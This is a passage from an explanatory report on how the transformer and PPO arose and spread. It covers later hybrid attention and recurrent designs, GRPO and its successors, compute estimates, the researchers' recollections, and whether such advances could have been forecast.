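*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares cached entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. The part of its cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model. The model also brings back a version of the encoder and decoder, with 20 layers each. Unlike in the 2017 encoder, tokens in this encoder cannot attend to later tokens. The decoder takes its long-range keys and values from the encoder's output, so most prompt tokens can skip the full decoder computation, which nearly halves the computation needed to process the prompt.

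A compute-equivalent gain for training would leave out most of these savings. They matter because people now use language models to read long documents and carry out long tasks, which were not part of the 2017 translation tests.

### Recurrent layers return

Other developers have replaced most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A common choice is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI. As *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains, a KDA layer keeps a memory matrix of fixed size, however long the text is. For each new token, the layer looks up the value that the matrix associates with the token's key, subtracts it from the token's value and writes the difference into the matrix.

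Suppose the matrix returns (2, 0) for a key of length 1, and the new value is (5, 1). If the layer writes the difference, (3, 1), at full strength, the same key will then return (5, 1). Adding the whole new value instead would make the key return (7, 1). Each row of the matrix also fades at its own rate, so the layer can forget some information faster than the rest.

Unlike an LSTM's memory, the new matrix is a linear function of the old one, so the layer can train on many tokens in parallel. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* tested KDA against Gated DeltaNet, a similar layer with one fading rate per attention head, in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. KDA's loss was about 0.02 lower.

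Several models use a similar mix of layers. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the layer counts for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shares for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2 state-space layers. The other figures come from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published designs.

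| Model | Recurrent layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | KDA | 69 of 93 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA | 34 of 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Gated DeltaNet | 3 in every 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 85 per cent |

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. At a million tokens, the model needs about a quarter of the memory and computation of a design that uses attention in every layer. This is roughly as expected, because attention accounts for most of the memory and computation at that length and only a quarter of the layers use it. The model also has no positional encoding, perhaps because its recurrent layers already read the tokens in order.

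Tan and colleagues examined 59 model releases from 14 families and could classify 58. None of the six classified releases from 2022 and 2023 combined different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. Some of these hybrids only mix local and long-range attention, so the increase isn't all due to recurrence.

The survey also lists 11 of the highest-scoring open-weight models in September 2026, five of which contain recurrent layers. Another of the 11, K2-Horizon, still uses full attention in every layer, though groups of heads share keys and values. Developers have not all moved in the same direction. MiniMax went from a hybrid with linear attention back to full attention, then to a mixture of full and sparse attention.

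All 11 models keep some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens or small groups of them. None of the 11 is entirely recurrent, although *Olmo Hybrid* lists open models that are, including an xLSTM. A plausible reason to keep both kinds of layer is that a fixed-size memory eventually has to discard details, while an attention layer can still retrieve them. Tan and colleagues caution that they chose the releases by hand and that a model's score also depends on its size, data and training, so the list cannot show that any one design causes better performance.

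The leading closed developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose little about the architecture of their current models. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its model trailed the best closed ones by three to six months on reasoning tests.

### From Dota 2 to InstructGPT

PPO's first famous success was OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Its policy network was an LSTM, which PPO kept improving through ten months of training. OpenAI did not train a comparable team with another algorithm, so the result does not show that PPO was the best choice.

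InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made PPO a standard tool for language models in 2022. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, using PPO and a reward network trained on people's rankings of answers. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

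That comparison reflects the whole procedure, including the written examples and the rankings, so it does not show how much PPO contributed over a simpler algorithm. Other developers nevertheless had good reason to copy the whole procedure, because it worked. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as popular in robotics, games and language models, and attributes this to its stability and ease of implementation.

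### GRPO and the value network

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), PPO's value network is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive in language models. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024 to do without it. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and answer i with reward r_i gets the advantage

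A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

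If only the first answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the computation used to generate them.

GRPO is similar to RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. In the first example, RLOO gives advantages of +0.67 and −0.67. GRPO differs mainly in that it divides by the standard deviation and keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

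DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the reinforcement learning for one version, R1-Zero, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute for its initial training on text. *SPS* (2026) describes GRPO as one of the most widely adopted reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

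DeepSeek still used GRPO for V4, but only to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had written. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the paper on the next model, reports no new algorithm at this stage of training and attributes the substantive changes to better data and more varied tasks.

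Some methods for training language models still use a value network. Khatri and colleagues mention VAPO, a 2025 method that trains the value network in advance and outperformed GRPO. This result supports the argument in *Unlocking the Critic* that the problem with value networks was how they were trained.

### Changing the ratio and the clipping

Several successors to GRPO also change the parts that it inherited from PPO. DAPO, from 2025, raises the upper clipping limit but not the lower one. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a good token whose probability was 1 per cent is no longer reinforced once it reaches 1.2 per cent. A higher limit lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise further, which helps to keep the model's answers varied.

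DAPO also gives equal weight to every token in the answers to the same question. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, so each token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer.

GSPO replaces the separate ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer. CISPO keeps a ratio for each token, but caps it and uses it as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient. Suppose a token has an advantage of +1, its ratio has reached 1.5 and the upper limit is 1.2. In PPO the token's gradient is zero. CISPO multiplies the token's ordinary policy gradient by 1.2, so the token still affects training.

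CISPO is therefore close to a plain policy gradient with limited weights. It is also roughly the opposite of the method that worked for Zhang and colleagues, who dropped the weights and kept the clipping. Researchers evidently do not yet agree which part of PPO's objective is essential.

### A comparison with 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues compared these methods in what they call the first large-scale systematic study of the subject, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Each update used 48 problems with 16 answers to each. Every 100 steps, they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

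They then fitted each run with a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is compute in GPU-hours, R_0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. A method can improve quickly and still have a low ceiling, so the method that leads in a short test may not be the best one with more compute.

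The first experiments changed one part of a GRPO-like recipe at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's objective. The software also affected the ceiling. The program that writes the answers and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, so PPO's ratio can differ from 1 before any update. Calculating the last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

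A recipe called ScaleRL combines the best choices, including CISPO. It had a higher ceiling than the published recipes in the comparison, which included GRPO, DAPO and recipes from Mistral and MiniMax. However, when Khatri and colleagues put the old components back into ScaleRL one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceilings stayed within about 0.02 of each other. Three repeats of ScaleRL had shown that differences of that size could be chance. Going back to DAPO's objective mostly made learning less efficient, reducing B from 2.01 to 1.77.

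The objective and the numerical precision therefore seemed decisive only when the training recipe was fragile. Implementation details had mattered in a similar way in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on robot tasks.

Changes to the scale of training raised the ceiling more reliably than swapping parts of ScaleRL did.

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
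| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

According to the formula, standard ScaleRL has achieved 97 per cent of its possible gain at 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with 66 per cent for the version with longer answers. If both start at a score of 0.30, the standard version scores 0.60 at that point and the version with longer answers scores 0.53. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the version with longer answers is ahead, with 0.64 to the standard version's 0.61.

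The fitted curves predicted longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The comparison is a limited test of PPO because none of the recipes had a value network and nearly all the tests used mathematics problems. The ranking also partly reflects how stable the recipes were under a limit on answer length. When Khatri and colleagues extended the GRPO run, it became unstable as more answers were cut off at the limit.

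GPU-hours also depend on both algorithmic efficiency and how busy the chips are. One of the largest efficiency gains came from letting the model keep generating answers while training continued, which reduced idle time. The study is therefore better evidence about which recipe gives the best results on modern hardware than about which objective needs the fewest FLOP.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker argues in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is deep neural networks, which became practical only after researchers ran them on graphics chips designed for video games.

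The transformer's early success fits this account in part. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, its advantage over a recurrent translation model came from using the chips more fully, not from doing less arithmetic.

This kind of success can also reinforce itself. DeepSeek wrote specialised software for V4 and published requests to chip makers. It calculates that its expert layers need at most one byte of communication between chips for every 6,144 FLOP, and it encourages chip designers to build for such ratios. It also proposes a simpler activation function, because the exponentials and divisions in the current one can delay the matrix multiplications. If chip makers follow this advice, a rival design that needs a different balance will start at a disadvantage.

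Hardware and habit explain only part of what developers kept. At long contexts, attention uses the most compute of any part of a transformer, so developers have had strong reasons to remove it. Several have replaced three-quarters of their attention layers with recurrent ones but kept the rest. That choice is better evidence of attention's value than its popularity in 2018, when few laboratories had tried a serious alternative at scale.

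The 11 leading open models are not independent tests, though, because their developers borrow from one another and could also copy one another's mistakes. GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's KDA, and Kimi K3 uses a compressed form of attention from DeepSeek.

PPO's popularity is weaker evidence than the Transformer's that it is better than the alternatives. Developers of language models adopted PPO along with the rest of the InstructGPT procedure, and many dropped its value network once they had a working method that needed less compute. Its use in robotics also owes much to parallel simulators and standard software.

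GRPO may be popular partly because of current hardware. It saves the memory that a value network would use but needs a group of answers to every question, which is worthwhile only if generating text takes little compute. In their standard runs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate answers and the other 16 to train the model.

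## How the two algorithms were made

The transformer appeared as a preprint on 12 June 2017, and PPO on 20 July. Both combined ideas that other researchers had already published. The transformer's development is much better documented, because its designers stated who did what, the conference made the paper's reviews public, and interviewers later questioned most of the team. The record for PPO consists of little more than the paper, the work it cites and its first author's earlier research.

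### Who did what on the transformer

The eight names on the transformer paper are in random order, and a footnote describes the contributions as equal. Vaswani and colleagues divided the credit as follows:

| Researcher | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea |
| Ashish Vaswani, Illia Polosukhin | Designed and programmed the first transformer models |
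| Noam Shazeer | Proposed scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads and the sine-and-cosine position encoding |
| Niki Parmar | Designed, tuned and evaluated many variants |
| Llion Jones | Looked after the first codebase, tried new variants, and worked on fast inference and visualisations |
| Łukasz Kaiser, Aidan Gomez | Designed and built tensor2tensor, the software that replaced the first codebase |

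According to the footnote, the new tensor2tensor software greatly improved the results and sped up the research, so some of the transformer's quality in 2017 may have come from better code.

Shazeer's account in The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview from after the release of GPT-3, matches the footnote. He remembers hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention, and he joined them enthusiastically.

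Shazeer's main complaint about LSTMs was that they used hardware inefficiently. On current chips, arithmetic takes little time compared with moving numbers out of memory. An LSTM that processes one sentence at a time reads each weight from memory, uses it in one multiplication and has to read it again for the next word. Shazeer estimates that reading weights takes up 99 per cent of the time for such a multiplication. Processing 500 sentences together allows 500 multiplications per read, but the intermediate results then fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the texts. A transformer can reuse each weight just as often by processing 500 words of one text together.

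The team gave the same motive in 2017, in more general terms. That August, Uszkoreit wrote that the transformer was a much better fit for modern hardware and sped up training by up to ten times. An early podcast interview, *Attention Is All You Need, with Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit*, also covers the search for a mechanism that was easier to run in parallel. Shazeer is therefore unlikely to have invented his explanation later.

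### Attention before the transformer

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier recurrent translators compressed the whole source sentence into one vector. Their system instead used a small network to score every source word before the decoder wrote each word, and gave the decoder a weighted average of the source positions. This raised the BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. The transformer later beat GNMT on the same language pair by about 2 points, although improvements are harder to achieve at higher scores.

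According to *Pandemonium*, an online history of the transformer, Bengio came up with the name "attention", and several other groups were exploring the same concept at the time.

The 2014 system still had recurrent layers and used attention only to connect the two languages. Later systems for reading comprehension, summarisation and other tasks used self-attention, which connects positions within one text. Nearly all of these also had a recurrent network.

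Vaswani and colleagues cite an exception, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), by Parikh, Täckström, Das and Uszkoreit. Its model used attention to compare the words of two sentences and predict whether one followed from the other. It had no recurrence and matched or beat earlier systems with almost ten times fewer parameters. Uszkoreit had therefore already seen attention work without recurrence when he proposed it for translation. Translation was a harder test because the output words have to be in the right order, whereas the 2016 model could work without any information about word order.

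Other groups had also removed recurrence from translation models. ByteNet, from DeepMind, appeared in October 2016, and ConvS2S, from Facebook, in May 2017, five weeks before the transformer. Both used convolutions, which can process a whole sentence in parallel. But the number of operations needed to relate two words grows with the distance between them, linearly in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet.

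ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU on English-to-German translation, slightly below Google's recurrent system, GNMT. ConvS2S scored slightly above GNMT, so a translator without recurrence had beaten Google's system before the transformer existed. Vaswani and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs was the first such model to rely entirely on self-attention, without recurrence or convolution.

Much of the rest of the design also came from earlier work. ConvS2S already had residual connections, a learned vector for each position and attention in every decoder layer. Layer normalisation, dropout, label smoothing and the Adam optimiser came from other papers. Vaswani and colleagues note that scaled dot-product attention is identical to an existing form of attention except for the division by √d_k. The main new elements were that division, the multiple heads, the sine-and-cosine encoding and the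 use of attention alone to connect positions.

### Schmidhuber's claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, traces the idea back to his own work of 1991. He described a slow network that continually rewrites the weights of a second, fast network. In modern notation, the slow network produces a key k_t and a value v_t at each step and updates the fast weights W by

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T.

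If W starts at zero, applying the fast weights to a query q gives

W_t q = (k_1 · q)v_1 + (k_2 · q)v_2 + … + (k_t · q)v_t.

Each value is weighted by the dot product of its key with the query, as in attention without the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber described this equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021).

In the earlier example with the tokens "the", "river" and "bank", the query for "bank" has dot products of 1, 4 and 3 with the three keys. The fast network's output would be

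1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 4) + 3 × (2, 2) = (7, 22).

The transformer's output was (0.69, 3.09) because softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Softmax also lets one token dominate the average, and it prevents a program from adding everything into a single matrix the way the fast network does. Fast weights are therefore a closer ancestor of linear attention, and of later recurrent layers such as Kimi Delta Attention, than of the 2017 transformer's attention.

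The usual reply to Schmidhuber is that the transformer's combination of parts and its results were new. The 1991 networks did not have stacked layers of multi-head attention, and Schmidhuber tested them on small artificial problems. Both sides can be right, since Schmidhuber could have written down the mechanism first and Vaswani and colleagues could still have been the first to build a system that beat the best existing translation systems. Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM but not fast weights, and Uszkoreit had a much more recent model to draw on in his own 2016 work.

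Shazeer told The Batch that his ideas come mostly from building on old ones. When the interviewer asked whose ideas came first, he said that each idea seemed to build on an earlier one.

### From conservative policy iteration to PPO

John Schulman, Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov designed PPO at OpenAI. Their paper does not list their individual contributions. Much of the approach came from Schulman's earlier work as a doctoral student at Berkeley, where he was first author of the papers on TRPO and generalized advantage estimation. He cofounded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate, according to Manke's interview with him.

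The research goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), which introduced conservative policy iteration. Their algorithm finds a policy π′ that looks better than the current one, but moves only part of the way towards it:

π_new = (1 − α)π_old + απ′.

If the old policy chooses an action 20 per cent of the time, π′ always chooses it, and α is 0.1, then the new policy chooses it 28 per cent of the time.

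Kakade and Langford proved that a small enough step of this kind improves the policy if π′ has a positive average advantage. In the form that the TRPO paper uses, the new return is at least the surrogate estimate minus

2εγα²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the largest average advantage of π′ in any state. The estimated gain shrinks in proportion to α, but the penalty shrinks with α². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the gain can be at most 1 when α is 0.01, and the penalty is about 2, so there is no guarantee. When α is 0.001, the gain can be as large as 0.1 and the penalty is only 0.02.

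Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks, because the mixture after 100 updates contains 101 networks. TRPO extended the bound to any new policy by replacing α with a measure of how far the new policy is from the old one. An algorithm could then keep adjusting a single network.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge this history by marking the surrogate objective with a superscript that stands for conservative policy iteration. Besides the clipped and penalty versions of PPO, they tried clipping the logarithm of the probability ratio, but this worked no better than clipping the ratio itself.

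Parts of PPO already existed in other forms. The adaptive penalty resembles a rule in the homework code for a Berkeley deep reinforcement learning course. That rule adjusted the optimiser's step size after each batch according to the KL divergence. ACER had already capped probability ratios to reduce noise. PPO's new idea was to use a cap, and take the minimum of the capped and uncapped objectives, to remove the incentive to change the policy further.

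### The DeepMind paper of July 2017

About two weeks before OpenAI published its PPO paper, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind published *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They used the version of PPO with the adaptive KL penalty to train simulated bodies to run, jump and crouch through obstacle courses.

The DeepMind team called its method "distributed PPO", so both the name and the penalty version must have reached DeepMind before OpenAI's paper came out. Schulman and colleagues call DeepMind's work concurrent, but it is better seen as early adoption, since it was not an independent discovery of the same algorithm. It also shows that a second laboratory could get impressive results without clipping, now the best-known part of PPO.

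OpenAI's paper has a similar demonstration, in which a simulated humanoid learns to run towards a moving target and to get up off the ground while cubes hit it.

### The compute behind the discoveries

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques found in two well-documented language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to find out whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic research. For each technique, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the original paper and added up the results. The total for the transformer, including the variants that tested individual components, was 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

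The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly the same total, about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. The big models for the two language pairs account for about 1.9 × 10^19, the two base models for about 2 × 10^18, and the 18 other variants in the German tests for about 1.8 × 10^19, assuming each variant trained for as long as the base model. On the same assumption, the runs would have taken the team's eight-GPU machine about 17 days.

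Vaswani and colleagues' own compute estimates, which reflect chip time, would put the reported experiments behind the transformer at about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP in total. By the same measure, training GNMT, the system the transformer replaced, once on French took more, 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Large discoveries did not need more compute than small ones. The table lists Barnett's estimates alongside the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small language models at a loss of 5.3.

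| Technique | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Gain on small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, over the LSTM | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 5.9 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.09 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44 |

SwiGLU's experiments used 14 times as much compute as the transformer's and produced a far smaller gain. They used more compute mostly because they were run later. Compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year among techniques that needed a significant amount, which would be a 12-fold increase between the two papers. Researchers use the chips they have, so the amount of compute is a poor guide to how difficult each discovery was.

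Barnett calls the estimates lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, because published papers leave out failed and preliminary experiments. Parmar's "countless" variants must have included many more than the 18 in the table of results. The estimates also leave out earlier research, such as the work on attention since 2014, and later tests at larger scale. But the discovery might have required less compute than the estimates, because a team with less compute might have used smaller models or stopped bad runs sooner.

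Barnett gives no figure for PPO, because the study covers only the initial training of language models. The settings in the PPO paper allow a rough estimate. The Atari network takes about 6 million FLOP to process one step of the game, and collecting a step and training on it three times takes about ten times that. PPO's 147 Atari runs of 10 million steps each therefore used about 9 × 10^16 FLOP, over 400 times less than Barnett's figure for the transformer. The robot tasks add very little, because their networks were tiny. This estimate excludes the game and physics simulators, the competing algorithms and any unreported tuning.

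### Reviews and early reactions

NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, published its three reviews of the transformer paper, all of them positive. The first reviewer called the paper a clear accept and wrote that it was already "the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to replicate the results. The reviewer thought none of the individual techniques was strikingly novel, but that combining them and getting the details right was a major achievement.

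The second reviewer called the architecture "entirely novel". This is compatible with the first reviewer's description, since a new arrangement can have familiar parts, and the history of attention supports the first reviewer. The third reviewer wrote only a few sentences, which praised the paper's clarity and asked for more detail.

The reviewers also found weaknesses. The first reviewer spent a lot of time reimplementing the model and had to look in the code for many settings that the paper left out. They also found that the learning-rate schedule mattered a lot and that plain gradient descent, which works for an LSTM, seemed to fail. The second reviewer asked for significance tests and for evidence that short paths between words help with long sentences. Tang and colleagues later looked for that evidence and mostly did not find it.

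None of the reviewers mentioned training a model once on a large collection of text and reusing it for many tasks, which became the transformer's most important use. The first reviewer expected a large and almost immediate effect on language processing, but gave reasons related to translation and similar tasks. The preprint was already popular when this reviewer wrote the review, so it was not an independent prediction of the paper's popularity. The conference gave its best-paper awards to other work.

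The PPO paper has remained a preprint, so there are no conference reviews to compare. When OpenAI announced PPO in July 2017, it said the algorithm was already its default for reinforcement learning because it was easy to use and performed well. This is useful evidence of what OpenAI's researchers preferred, but OpenAI was also promoting the algorithm.

PPO has no published reviews, so there is no record of anyone checking its code as the first transformer reviewer checked the transformer's. OpenAI released its code, which allowed others to find the details missing from the paper, but Engstrom and colleagues did not publish their list of nine code-level optimizations until 2020.

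In 2017, Schulman and colleagues discussed only simulated robots and games. They did not foresee a second use for PPO's probability ratio in language models, where it can also correct for differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model.

### Recollection and hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected. Fischhoff and Beyth showed this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). They asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

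The transformer's designers may have made the same mistake. In 2024, seven of them appeared together at a conference run by the chip maker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, the name "transformer" reflected an ambition to process every type of data, including text, images and biological data, and Gomez said this goal "was there on day zero".

Documents from 2017 support part of this. Vaswani and colleagues tested their model on translation and on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar. In August, Uszkoreit wrote that the team had already begun to apply the transformer to images and video, but he did not mention biological data. The general ambition therefore existed by August 2017, but the documents cannot show that it existed from the beginning or was as broad as it later seemed.

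Shazeer's recollection of being surprised is easier to believe, because hindsight usually makes people think they saw things coming. He told The Batch that he was "very pleasantly surprised" by transfer learning, in which a developer trains a model once at great expense and then adapts it cheaply to many tasks. He said this really began for transformers with BERT, which Google published in 2018.

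*Pandemonium* refers to an email in which Bahdanau described attention, his own discovery, as an idea that was bound to appear around that time. Parallel work by other groups makes this plausible, but he wrote the email after attention had become famous, so his view needs more caution.

Later accounts also simplify who deserves credit. NVIDIA's page calls Vaswani the "lead author", although the paper lists its authors in random order. The 2017 footnote is more reliable on this point because all eight researchers put their names to the paper soon after doing the work. But it records only what they agreed to say about themselves, and it leaves out people who helped without being authors.

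Papers can also leave out the order of events. Vaswani and colleagues justify self-attention with three theoretical criteria, as if the design had followed from them. Jones said at the NVIDIA event that the team had recently begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised when it got better. The title "Attention Is All You Need" came from that result. The criteria may explain why they began the project, but the final design came partly from trial and error. Dated code and messages from the spring of 2017 could show how much each contributed.

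All these recollections come from researchers whose idea succeeded. Kaiser had earlier worked on the Extended Neural GPU, a convolutional network also meant to reduce sequential computation. It never became widely used, so interviewers have had little reason to ask how confident he was about it at the time.

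## Whether such advances could have been foreseen

Before the summer of 2017, past trends made further improvement easy to predict, and several groups had already guessed that networks would do better without recurrence. It was much harder to predict which design would succeed, and the size of its effect was hard to judge even after publication.

### Expert forecasts from 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers conducted in May and June 2016, almost a year before the transformer appeared. The respondents, 21 per cent of those invited, had published at one of two leading conferences in 2015. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049.

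Hindsight cannot have affected these dates, but even an accurate one would not be evidence that anyone foresaw the transformer. The dates concern what AI would be able to do, not how it would do it. The survey covered 32 such milestones and asked how inputs such as better hardware affect progress, but its list of topics includes nothing about network design. A respondent who expected excellent machine translation by 2024 could have expected it to come from better recurrent networks. That was a reasonable view, since the recurrent translator RNMT+ beat the big transformer in 2018.

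The translation forecast is also hard to score, because whether machines have reached human level depends on the languages, the texts and the skill of the human translators. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019, one group of nine respondents gave a median of ten years for an even chance of human-level translation. That points to 2029, five years later than the 2016 forecast, even though the transformer was introduced between the two surveys. Individual answers ranged from one year to 200. Nine people are too few to show that experts had become more pessimistic, and the two surveys combined the answers differently.

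The wording of a question could move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 45 years. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is logically similar, and the answer was 122 years. Because the answers depended so much on wording, a forecast that is off by a few years is weak evidence about the forecaster's foresight.

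Grace and colleagues wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in many fields of research has been surprisingly regular. They suggested that experts could use this regularity in their forecasts.

### Steady trends and sudden discoveries

The regularity was visible before 2017. Grace and colleagues cite trends in computer vision, game playing and programs for the satisfiability problem in logic. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which other researchers ran satisfiability programs from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress over those twenty years.

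But Ho and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which only 30 to 43 per cent improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size and many stagnated. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have expected better algorithms for language, but with less confidence than the satisfiability programs alone would justify.

If progress in language models came mainly from rare discoveries, it might have sped up after the transformer. Ho and colleagues tested for a speed-up by letting the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. The later rate was much faster when they chose 2017, but the difference was usually small when they chose another year. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

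The result for 2017 is weaker evidence for the transformer's importance than it looks. The earliest modern, decoder-only transformer in the data dates from 2018, so a speed-up caused by the transformer should also appear when the change in pace is assumed to start at the beginning of 2018, but that test showed only a slight increase. However, the test had little statistical power. It was also a test for a lasting change of pace, so it could have missed a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

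Gundlach and colleagues describe a much more uneven history, in which rare changes of architecture interrupt long periods of small refinements. In their reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the later correction of the balance between parameters and data account for 88 per cent of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A smooth efficiency trend is compatible with the transformer's sudden arrival. In their fits, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so an unchanged design appears to double in efficiency relative to LSTMs about every 17 months as budgets rise. The curve is smooth because spending grew smoothly. Someone who extended the earlier trend could have predicted much of the later improvement without anticipating the transformer. This explanation depends on extrapolating from very small models, but it does mean that a smooth efficiency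 curve is poor evidence of a steady supply of discoveries.

The transformer's improvement in translation was large enough to notice at the time. It matched GNMT's French score about nine months later, with about a ninth of the compute. The median estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given result halves every seven and a half months. At that rate, a ninefold reduction should take about two years, so a forecast based on the trend would have been a little over a year behind. The comparison is rough because the trend comes from a different task and its estimate includes the transformer's own contribution.

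Even the average rate of progress is uncertain. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho's best guess is that better software, including better training data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten each year. His 80 per cent range is from a factor of two to a factor of fifty.

### How often to expect a large advance

Another approach is to ignore the content of the research and count how often large advances happen. Suppose the transformer was the only advance of its size in ten years. If such advances arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is

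1 − e^(−3/10) ≈ 0.26.

One event gives very little information about the rate, however. The 95 per cent interval for λ, the expected number of advances per decade, runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. At the lower end, the chance of one or more advances in a decade is 2.5 per cent (1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025). At the upper end, the chance of no more than one is 2.5 per cent (e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025). The chance of at least one advance in three years could therefore be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to 81 per cent.

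The answer also depends on what counts as a large advance. PPO would count if judged by its adoption, but not if judged by its compute savings, which nobody has measured. Including PPO gives two large advances in the decade.

| Large advances in ten years | Chance of another within three years | 95% interval for the rate per decade | Resulting range for the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (transformer) | 26% | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.8% to 81% |
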